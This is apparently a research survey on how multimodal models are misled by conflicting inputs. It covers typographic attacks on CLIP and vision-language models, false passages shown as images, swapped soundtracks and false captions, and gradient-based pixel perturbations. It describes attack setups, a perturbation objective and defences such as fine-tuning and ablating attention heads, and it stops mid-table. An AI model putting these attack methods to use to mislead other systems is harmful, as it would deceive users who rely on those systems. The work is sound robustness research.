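According to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He then proposed attacks with written words as a research topic. OpenAI published the results in March 2021 and introduced the name "typographic attacks". Its researchers had found units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, so dollar signs on a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting also works. In an OpenAI example shown by the technology news site The Decoder, a handwritten note made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. By 2024, researchers were testing full vision-language models in the same way. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves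 with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that included GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5.

Contrastive encoders learn to read because reading helps them match pictures with captions. If the caption of a book cover is the book's title, an encoder can match the two without recognising anything else. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches.

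To test how much CLIP relies on this text, Lin and colleagues erased it from the images and measured how well they still matched their captions. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similarly shaped areas elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. The builders of LAION-2B had used CLIP's own scores to discard image-caption pairs below 0.28, so CLIP's tendency to score images with readable text higher influenced the data used to train later encoders. Lin and colleagues also trained new encoders on data with a lot of repeated text. These encoders became good at detecting text but lost most of their general ability to match images with captions.

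### Ninety-nine contrastive encoders

The SCAM dataset has 1,162 photographs, which nine people took with different phones. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and the dataset covers 660 objects and 206 words. Every photograph has a clean version, in which the note's own colour covers the writing, and a synthetic version, in which the word appears in a computer font. The scene is otherwise the same, so the difference in accuracy between versions with and without the word measures the word's effect. The only possible answers are the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%, and an encoder that scores far below that usually chooses the word.

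Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive encoders. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and printed ones by 36. The encoder used in LLaVA, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, fell from 99.2% on the clean photographs to 33.9% with handwriting. Encoder size had no noticeable correlation with accuracy under attack.

An overall correlation could miss an effect of size, because the encoders also differ in training data. But even among encoders trained on the same data, the larger one sometimes scores higher under attack and sometimes lower. In SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training objective, the large encoder scored 86.5% under attack and the base version 81.0%, both at a resolution of 256 pixels. In NLLB-CLIP, a multilingual family, the large encoder scored 61.4% and the base version 76.7%.

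One design choice that seems to matter more than size is the patch size, the width in pixels of the squares into which an encoder divides the image. Westerhoff and colleagues compared six encoders trained on LAION-2B, listed here from smallest to largest:

| Encoder | Patch size | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 32 | 74.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 16 | 69.2% |
| ViT-L-14 | 14 | 62.5% |
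| ViT-H-14 | 14 | 63.0% |
| ViT-g-14 | 14 | 61.9% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 14 | 70.9% |

They conclude that smaller patches generally make an encoder more vulnerable, perhaps because they capture letters in more detail. The largest encoder is an exception, and encoder size also varies in most rows. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 are easier to compare because they have nearly the same number of parameters. The appendix gives results for both on six training datasets. ViT-B-16, which has the smaller patches, did worse on five of them, by between 5 and 21 points, and about 5 points better on LAION-400M.

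Training data matters at least as much. The next table compares encoders of the same design, ViT-B-16, each trained on one of ten datasets. CommonPool is a large collection of captioned web images, and most of its versions in the table keep only the image-caption pairs that pass a filter.

| Training data | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 91.8% |
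| CommonPool, filtered by image content | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| DataComp, large | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 69.0% |
| DataComp, extra large | 68.4% |

The scores span 23 points, though the encoders are all the same size. Training on CommonPool filtered by CLIP score gave a result more than 17 points lower than training on the unfiltered pool. The filter used another of OpenAI's encoders, which scored only 40.1% under attack. This fits the account by Lin and colleagues, in which an encoder that relies on reading text in images selects data that trains the next encoder to do the same. The three lowest-scoring encoders also trained for much longer, which may explain part of their weakness. But the other seven all trained for the same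 length of time and still differ by more than 20 points.

ViT-B-32 encoders trained on small or medium samples of CommonPool were about as accurate with the misleading word as without it, probably because they had never learned to recognize written words. One scored 89.3% on the clean photographs and 91.0% on the attacked ones, while those trained on the least data scored around 75% on both. Such an encoder would be hard to mislead with written words, but it would be a poor basis for a model that has to read documents.

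The training method had a smaller effect. With the same data, two SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and two CLIP encoders averaged 69.0%. Nearly all of the difference came from the larger encoder in each pair.

### Full models with larger backbones

For the full models, Westerhoff and colleagues asked what the image showed and offered the object and the written word as options (a) and (b). They tested twelve models, including these:

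| Model | Clean photographs | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
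| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The largest LLaVA and Gemma models resist the attack far better than the smaller ones. Both the large and small models recognise almost every object in the clean photographs, so better recognition can't explain the difference. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a weak encoder.

However, neither family improves at the middle size. LLaVA-1.6 13B got five fewer photographs right than the 7B model, and Gemma 3 12B scored six points lower than the 4B model. Results are similar on PAINT and RTA-100, two older sets of photographs with handwritten words. Gemma 3 12B again did worse than the 4B model on both, while LLaVA-1.6 13B gained one point on PAINT and five on RTA-100. Accuracy then jumps by 27 points in LLaVA and 30 in Gemma from the middle size to the largest, which suggests that resistance does not grow steadily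 with the number of parameters.

LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, so the step to 34B again switches to a separately pretrained backbone. The 7B version comes with either Mistral or Vicuna, and the 13B version uses Vicuna, so even the first step may change more than size. The Gemma 3 models share an encoder, so encoder size can't explain the jump at 27B. Westerhoff and colleagues don't report what else differs between these models. The jump could come from language model size, training, or a threshold that only the largest model has passed, and three models per family are too few to tell which.

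Comparisons between model families also suggest that size is not the main cause. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters but scored 14 points lower than LLaVA-1.6 34B. LLaVA-Llama3 8B scored 39.5%, 19 points lower than LLaVA-1.6 7B. These last two models use the same encoder and are almost the same size, so the backbone's pretraining or the later training must account for most of the gap between them.

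LLaVA-1.6 34B reads text in images better than the smaller versions and is also the hardest to fool, so its resistance doesn't come from failing to read the note. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in pictures, the Vicuna 7B version of LLaVA-1.6 scores 63.8%, the 13B version 66.9% and the 34B version 69.3%. Better reading may not help in general, though, since Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the models that read better were more vulnerable.

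The 34B model scored 84.9% with an encoder that scores 33.9% on its own, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the object, even when the encoder alone matches the image to the word. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*. They found images in which LLaVA could tell the object from the word but CLIP, with the same type of encoder, could not. CLIP succeeded when they gave it more specific labels, such as one for a picture of a cat with the word "dog" written on it, so its original mistake came partly from having only "cat" and "dog" to choose from.

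Full models benefited from a similar change. Cheng and colleagues reduced the average loss of accuracy from 42.07% to 13.90% by using prompts that asked for more description of the image. Westerhoff and colleagues only added a sentence telling the model not to be fooled by typographic attacks, which made almost no difference. Describing the image probably helps because it adds words about the object to the text the model answers from, which a warning does not do.

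### A more resistant encoder in the same full model

To test whether the encoder is the weak point, Westerhoff and colleagues trained a new version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They kept the language model (Vicuna 7B), the training data and the training procedure, but replaced OpenAI's encoder with ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336. The new encoder has a similar architecture but was trained differently. On its own, it scored 74.8% under attack, more than twice the original encoder's score.

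| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B with OpenAI's encoder | With the CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Printed word | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| PAINT | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| RTA-100 | 48.3% | 47.3% |

The new model was no more resistant. It also did worse on the clean photographs and on six standard benchmarks, so it scored low under attack partly because it is a weaker model overall. But its normalized accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51% with handwritten words, so general weakness doesn't fully explain the low score.

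One likely reason is that the encoder test and the full model use different parts of the encoder's output. The test compares captions with a single vector that summarises the whole picture. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that full models often have no such summary vector and use the vectors of all the patches. The new encoder may give the word little weight in its summary vector but still represent it clearly in the vectors of the patches that cover the sticky note, in which case the backbone would still receive the word.

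The training may also have suited the new encoder badly, because Westerhoff and colleagues used the original procedure without tuning its settings. They tested only one small backbone and one replacement encoder. They also cite an experiment where a different encoder, trained to withstand adversarial changes to pixels, made LLaVA more resistant to misleading words. The result shows that an encoder's score alone is a poor guide to how well the full model resists such words, but another encoder could still help.

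Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the encoder matters. They looked for the parts of it that carry written words, working with attention heads, the units that move information between patches. For each head, they drew random directions in the space of its outputs and scored every patch:

score = A · (V − F)

Here A is the share of the head's attention that goes to the patch, V is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. A patch scores high if the head attends to it and its V is above F. When the high scores fall on the printed word, the head probably carries the word's meaning. Liu and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero inside several full models. They report that accuracy rose substantially on questions about images with misleading words, without further training. This doesn't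 change the backbone, so at least part of the weakness must come from the encoder.

Another approach is to let the question influence the encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes an instruction along with the image. A false label in the middle of the image misled the encoder less when the instruction was to ignore text.

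### The same passage as text and as an image

The words in an image can also be a whole passage, as in a screenshot or a scanned page. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models the same passage either as text or as a picture of that text. They first asked each model every question five times without a passage, and kept the questions it answered the same way every time. Then they added a passage that contradicted the model's answer. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

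They compared the two forms with a normalized gap:

gap = (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text) × 100

F_image is the share of questions on which the model follows the passage when it is a picture, and F_text is the share when it is text. A positive gap (F_image minus F_text) means that the model follows the passage more often as a picture. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each of the two datasets, although earlier studies had mostly found a preference for text. The effect was strong only in some of the commercial models. On ConflictQA, where a language model wrote the passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53% of them as pictures and 21% as text. For most of the open models, the two shares differed by only a few points.

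Three open model families include two sizes each. The table shows how often each model followed the contradicting passage. The percentages are calculated from the absolute and normalized gaps that Lee and colleagues report, so they may be off by about a point. NQ-SWAP, the second dataset, uses real passages with only the answer replaced.

| Model | ConflictQA, text | ConflictQA, picture | NQ-SWAP, text | NQ-SWAP, picture |
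|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 86% | 63% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% | 92% | 65% | 69% |
| InternVL3-38B | 88% | 88% | 60% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 92% | 77% | 57% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 89% | 80% | 57% | 47% |

The larger models followed the passages almost as often as the smaller ones, and the biggest change was an increase. On NQ-SWAP, LLaVA-1.6 34B followed 47% of the passages shown as pictures and the 7B model only 28%, although both followed 57% of them as text. The larger model can probably read the pictures more reliably, so false words in them have more influence. In the SCAM photographs, the model could check the word against the visible object, but here it can check the passage only against its own knowledge. That knowledge is sometimes wrong, so following the passage isn't always a mistake.

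In a second test, the models received two false passages together, one as text and one as a picture. The passages supported different answers, while the model's own answer was correct. The order of the passages often decided which one a model followed. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69 when the picture came first and +74 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever came last. Phi3.5 had shown the opposite tendency in the tests by Deng and colleagues. Reversing the order switched the overall preference between text and picture in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in six on NQ-SWAP.

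Larger models depended less on the order on ConflictQA, but not on NQ-SWAP. On ConflictQA, reversing the order changed the preference in 60.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33.3% for the 32B model, and in 66.6% for InternVL3-8B and 39.1% for the 38B model. On NQ-SWAP, it changed the preference in roughly 30% of cases at both sizes. LLaVA-1.6 almost never changed its preference, because it favoured the ordinary text in either order.

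A model that depends less on the order of picture and text can still follow false passages. On ConflictQA with the picture first, InternVL3 followed one of the two false passages in about 93% of cases at 8B and 71% at 38B, while Qwen2.5-VL went from 86% at 7B to 76% at 32B. With the text first, both families stayed between 85% and 88% at either size. On NQ-SWAP, InternVL3 stayed near 60% in both orders. Larger size therefore helped in one order on one dataset, and some of that gain may come from answers that varied between the three attempts.

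Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples of conflicting evidence, most of them questions with a false passage shown as an image. On ConflictQA, the share of false image passages the model followed fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, while the share of true ones it followed rose from 80.4% to 83.9%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model modestly more selective without a larger backbone.

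The way a model prepares an image can also change which form it follows. LLaVA-1.6 processes pictures as views of 336 by 336 pixels, while Qwen2.5-VL keeps them closer to their original dimensions. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-VL's pictures in LLaVA's way, without changing its weights, its gap on NQ-SWAP went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to the −34.9 of LLaVA-1.6 7B. LLaVA changed much less when they resized its pictures in Qwen's way, so preparation is only part of the difference between the two families.

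Resolution also affects which words current commercial models can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with two overlaid phrases, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both phrases in 96% of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined phrase in at least 94% of cases when the prompt explained the two layers, but none read the shaded one in more than 1%. At 64 by 64 pixels the outlines disappeared, and all six models read the shaded phrase in more than 93% of cases. The test included a stronger and a lighter model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the stronger models had the same difficulty with the shaded phrase as the lighter ones.

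## Conflicts among sound, video and text

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer a question about one part of a video when another part contradicts it. Its benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 short clips in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell, and 658 copies with a soundtrack from a different kind of clip, such as a barking dog.

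The model answers two questions about each clip by choosing from a list of classes. For one it picks the class that best describes what the video shows, and for the other the class that best describes the sound. For the church bell with the barking soundtrack, the right answers are the bell for the video and the dog for the sound.

The clips come from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled by sound. Chen and colleagues first removed sounds without a clear visible source. They then used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to check that each object was visible and each sound audible, and two people reviewed the clips that passed. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is also one of the tested models, so the selection may favour it.

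### Swapped soundtracks

| Model | Picture question, matching sound | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, matching sound | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7% | 91.9% | 57.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
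| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |
| ChatBridge | 51.6% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 7.1% |
| PandaGPT | 28.8% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% |

When the soundtrack was swapped, no model answered much more than a quarter of the sound questions correctly. Among the Gemini models, scores rose with price, as we would expect if size helped. But Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 11 points lower than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the sound questions, though 25 points higher on the picture questions.

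These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. The sizes of the Gemini models are unknown, and 2.5 Pro belongs to a later generation than the other two. The Qwen models also come from different generations and were trained differently. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, so it is the smaller of the two Qwen models if size means active parameters.

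The scores with matching sound are also a poor baseline for the sound questions, because a model can answer from the picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the sound questions rose from 60.4% to 95.6%. It must have named the sound the visible object normally makes.

A better baseline is the score with black frames, which leave the model only the sound. The newer Qwen3-Omni-30B recognised sounds better in this test, scoring 44.7% against 33.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. But when the picture conflicted with the sound, Qwen3-Omni-30B kept only 33% of its baseline accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 75%.

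### Weak sound recognition or a preference for the picture

Chen and colleagues suspect that models fail on the sound questions because they represent sound weakly, not because they prefer vision. They point out that every model scores much lower on sound than on pictures even when the two match. The Qwen comparison doesn't fit this explanation easily, since the model that recognises sound better did worse when sound and picture conflicted. But that model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, also recognises objects better, so its representation of the sound may still be weak compared with its representation of the picture.

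Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe what it saw and heard in clips with matching or swapped soundtracks. A language model scored the descriptions of the sound against captions written by people, giving 60% for matching clips and 23% for swapped ones.

The researchers then converted the model's internal vectors for the soundtrack into words, and found that these words covered 61.4% of the sound content. This score isn't fully comparable with the other two, because a long list of words can include the right one among many wrong ones. But when the researchers blocked the model's later layers from using the video, its descriptions of swapped soundtracks improved. This suggests that, at least in this model, the video suppressed information about the sound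 that the model already held.

Models of the same size can differ greatly at recognising sounds. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested VideoLLaMA 2.1 and VITA 1.5, which both have 7 billion parameters. VideoLLaMA identified 35.3% of the events in the VGGSound dataset from sound alone, and VITA only 2.5%. A specialised classifier with 0.16 billion parameters, trained on this dataset, identified 51.9%. Recognising sounds therefore doesn't require a large model, although the classifier can't answer open questions.

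Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the sequence draws on the others. Text received 81% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56% in VideoLLaMA2. They then left out the text and compared attention to the video under the two questions:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

Here μ₁ is the average attention to the video when the question is about the picture, μ₂ is the average when the question is about the sound, and s is the pooled standard deviation. A positive d means the model attends more to the video when the question is about the picture. The same formula gives d for the soundtrack, where a negative value means the model attends more to the sound when the question is about the sound.

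In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, both attention values had the expected sign and were larger for swapped soundtracks than for matching ones, peaking around layer 17 for video and layer 22 for sound. In VideoLLaMA2, swapping the soundtrack made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B therefore shifts its attention in the right direction, but it still gets three quarters of the questions about sound wrong when the soundtrack conflicts with the video. Researchers dispute how well attention measures an input's influence on the answer.

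### False captions and long irrelevant text

In another test, Chen and colleagues left the soundtrack unchanged and put a false caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle in it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on questions about the picture and from 46.6% to 12.0% on questions about the sound. The false caption lowered accuracy more than a swapped soundtrack did on both types of question.

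The larger models resisted false captions much better on picture questions. The captions lowered accuracy by 39 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared with 16.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6 for Qwen3-Omni-30B. On sound questions, false captions lowered every model's accuracy. Among the additional models in the appendix, which include both Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni-30B, the largest drop was 22.7 points.

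Chen and colleagues also added 10,000 random tokens to the question, far more irrelevant text than Deng and colleagues used with still images. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost 13 points on picture questions and 12 on sound questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost at most 10.4 on either. Qwen3-Omni-30B lost a great deal on both, although it had almost ignored the false caption on picture questions, so its resistance to false captions didn't carry over to random text.

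Chen and colleagues attribute this result to a difference between commercial and open models. However, they describe putting the random text after the question in the main experiment but before it in the tests of additional models, so the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B may not be comparable with the others.

### Does targeted tuning beat size?

To improve Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Chen and colleagues took 1,207 matching clips from AudioSet's training set and put each clip's soundtrack on ten clips from other classes. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA to answer both questions about every clip. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

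| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Picture question, matching sound | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| Picture question, swapped sound | 58.7% | 94.4% |
| Picture question, false caption | 37.8% | 91.9% |
| Picture question, 10,000 random tokens | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| Sound question, matching sound | 46.6% | 88.1% |
| Sound question, swapped sound | 25.2% | 79.8% |
| Sound question, false caption | 12.0% | 28.6% |
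| Sound question, 10,000 random tokens | 34.8% | 28.4% |

On questions about sound in clips with swapped soundtracks, the tuned model scored more than three times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted tuning works better than scaling alone. This is true of the conflict the model was trained on, but the training and test sets take their clips from the same collection and use the same questions.

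To test how much the model learned beyond its training material, Chen and colleagues trained another version on only 29 of the 58 classes. With swapped soundtracks, its accuracy on sound questions rose from 24.6% to 55.1% for the classes it had not trained on, and from 27.4% to 53.1% for the others. Because the two groups scored about the same, unfamiliar classes can't explain the gap between these scores and 79.8%. Training on fewer and less varied clips is a more likely reason. The score of 55.1% on untrained classes is still more than twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the tuning did teach something that applies to new sounds.

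False captions, however, cut the tuned 7B model's accuracy on sound questions from 88.1% to 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-30B started at 57 to 60% and lost at most 22.7 points, so each still scored at least 34%. All three resisted false captions on these questions better than the tuned model, without its special training. On picture questions, the tuned model resisted false captions well, although its training included none.

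The gains were smaller on AVHBench, an existing benchmark of conflicts between sound and video. The model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% when it had to avoid reporting sounds that only the picture suggested, and from 80.7% to 85.3% on the reverse task. But its accuracy at judging whether the sound and video belonged together stayed at 49.6%.

Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, found a similar result with VideoLLaMA 2-7B. Under all three training configurations meant to align sound and video, the model stayed near chance at judging whether the sound matched the video. The training changed how readily the model answered yes or no, but not how accurately it judged the match.

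Another test removed one input and added "None of the above" to the options. The tuned model chose this option in 90% of cases when asked what black frames showed, compared with 11% before tuning and 15% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. But it never chose this option when asked about a silent soundtrack.

In Chen and colleagues' tests without the extra option, the tuned model named the visible object's sound in only 16% of silent clips, compared with 54% before tuning. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the model still infers the sound from the visible object. It seems to have learned to ignore the picture when answering about sound, but not to recognise that there was no sound.

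Having the models reason step by step in writing before answering didn't solve the problem either. It raised the original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on conflicting sound questions from 25.2% to 31.2% but lowered its accuracy on picture questions, with or without conflict. It also lowered the tuned model's accuracy on sound questions, from 88.1% to 58.5% with matching sound and from 79.8% to 55.1% with swapped sound.

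The researchers think the model describes the picture in its reasoning and is then misled by its own description. But accuracy fell even more when the sound matched the picture, and in that case a description of the picture would point to the right answer. Perhaps the model learned to answer immediately and does worse when it has to write something else first.

Tuning made a 7B model much better at handling this kind of conflict without adding parameters. Chen and colleagues didn't tune a larger model in the same way, so their results don't show how much more a larger size would help.

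### Three inputs with three different answers

MMA-Bench questions specify which input the model should use. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, instead tested which input models favor when the question doesn't specify one. They gave ten models 1,000 cases in which a sentence, an image and a sound each belonged to a different category, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. They asked what each example was "mainly about" and offered one answer option for each input. Because no option is wrong, the test measures which input models prefer rather than how well they resist misleading ones.

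Eight of the ten models chose the image's option in more than half of cases, up to 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text's option in 52%. No model chose the sound's option in more than 21% of cases, and most chose it in 10% or less.

Yan and colleagues also gave the models only two inputs at a time. All ten favoured the image over either the text or the sound, and the text over the sound. Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni favoured the image when given only an image and text, but favoured the text when they also had a sound. This makes it hard to assign a model a fixed order of preference.

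The results don't show a clear effect of size. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the image at both 3B and 7B, while the newer Qwen3-Omni-30B slightly favoured the text. Whether a model favoured images also didn't predict how well it resisted a false caption. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favoured images over text here, but in MMA-Bench a false caption halved its accuracy on questions about the picture. It may have given the caption more weight because a caption is supposed to describe the video.

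### Sound against text

Without a picture, text usually wins. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, tested models that take only sound and text, using recordings with true, false and irrelevant descriptions. The prompt warned that the description might be wrong. SALMONN, one of the models, comes in two sizes:

| Task | SALMONN-7B, no description | SALMONN-7B, false description | SALMONN-13B, no description | SALMONN-13B, false description |
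|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday sounds | 62.2% | 1.7% | 70.0% | 2.7% |
| Recognising vocal sounds | 60.5% | 25.1% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Recognising emotion in speech | 25.1% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 0.0% |

When given false descriptions, the 13B model scored only one point higher than the 7B model on everyday sounds and no higher on the other two tasks, although it did much better on emotions without them. Size also had no consistent effect on resistance to irrelevant descriptions. On everyday sounds, irrelevant descriptions switched 62% of the 13B model's answers between right and wrong, compared with 26% of the 7B model's. On emotions, they switched 5% of the 13B model's answers and 36% of the 7B model's.

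Larger versions of Audio-Flamingo2 did modestly better on the everyday sounds. False descriptions turned 66.4% of the model's correct answers wrong at 0.5B, 59.3% at 1.5B and 58.7% at 3B, so almost all the improvement came with the first increase in size. Wang and colleagues' combined score for resisting false and irrelevant text rises from 58.1 at 0.5B to 60.7 at 3B. But in their main results they report 58.4 for the same 3B model, which would leave almost no improvement.

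Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution may require new architectures rather than larger models, but they didn't test any changes to the architecture. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B further on 1,000 conflicting examples, which raised its accuracy with false descriptions from 1.5% to 42.1% on everyday sounds and from 0% to 43.8% on emotions. Changing the prompt helped far less. With the best prompt, accuracy on everyday sounds was 17.4% according to the paper's text, or 6.9% according to its table.

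The training raised accuracy on vocal sounds, which it didn't include, only from 11.8% to 17.7% when the descriptions were false. The model also made less use of true descriptions after training, and its accuracy on emotions when given true descriptions fell from 100% to 60.6%.

Speech is a better test of whether poor sound recognition explains the preference for text, because models can understand it almost perfectly. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired 57,602 recordings with transcripts in which one detail was false, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats", and told the models to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of cases, although it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone. When Billa replaced the recording with its accurate transcript, giving the model two conflicting texts, Gemini followed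 the false one in only 1.6% of cases.

GPT-4o showed an even larger difference, with 23.2% for speech and 0.9% for text. Both models could therefore follow the instruction about which source to trust, but they did so less reliably when told to trust the audio. Poor recognition can't explain Gemini's errors, and most of GPT-4o's are also hard to explain that way.

Two open models of similar size were easier to mislead, but by different amounts. Ultravox, with 8 billion parameters, followed the false transcript in 48.8% of cases, and Qwen2-Audio-7B did so in 63.2%. Billa then trained different parts of Ultravox on conflicting examples. Training the language model made Ultravox follow false transcripts less often, while training only the connector made it follow them more often. This suggests that the language model has more influence than the connector on whether Ultravox follows a false transcript.

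Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, examined the internal workings of the same two open models. When they disabled the components most important for processing the text, Ultravox followed the speech in 81–95% of cases, depending on the kind of conflict, compared with 18–37% before. The speech information was therefore available to the model, but the text had kept it from determining the answer.

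### Irrelevant sound beside a text question

Size seems to help more when the sound is irrelevant and the text contains everything the model needs. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added silence, noise or everyday sounds to written questions about mathematics, science and other subjects. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni at 3B and 7B, and Voxtral at 3B and 24B. In general, the larger models lost less accuracy, and fewer of their answers changed between right and wrong.

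Most of the disturbance does not show up in the average loss of accuracy. On the mathematics questions, everyday sounds lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy only from 79.2% to 77.9%, but about 10% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Even silence changed about as many answers, although accuracy stayed the same.

Larger models may be more stable partly because the questions are easier for them, which leaves fewer answers uncertain enough for a small disturbance to change. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Omni was more stable than some other models of similar size, which they attribute to factors such as training data. A 3B model can also become more stable without new training. When Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered each mathematics question eight times and gave the most common answer, irrelevant sound changed only 4 to 6% of the final answers.

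## Comparisons of architectures at similar size

In one controlled test of architecture, Westerhoff and colleagues swapped the encoder, but this did not improve resistance to misleading words in images. Other researchers have varied the encoder, the connector or the fusion method (the way a model combines its inputs), but most tested perturbed, corrupted or missing inputs rather than false ones.

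### Pixel perturbations and a larger backbone

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, changed one part of LLaVA at a time and measured how well each version withstood computed pixel changes. To test size, they compared Vicuna backbones of 7 and 13 billion parameters behind the same encoder. The attack looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit ε:

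maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every value in δ between −ε and ε

Here x is the image, f the model, y the right answer and L the model's error. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means the attack can change each value by at most 8. The weak attack computes the change once, while the strong ones refine it over 100 steps. The attacker knows the weights of the model under attack, so the 13B model is tested on perturbations computed specifically for it.

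The table shows each model's score at ε = 8/255 as a share of its original score, calculated from the published scores. The first two tests measure captioning and the other four measure question answering. "Strong attack" means the more advanced of the two 100-step attacks.

| Test | Weak attack, 7B | Weak attack, 13B | Strong attack, 7B | Strong attack, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 80% | 86% | 11% | 6% |
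| Flickr30k captions | 82% | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| OK-VQA | 81% | 81% | 26% | 37% |
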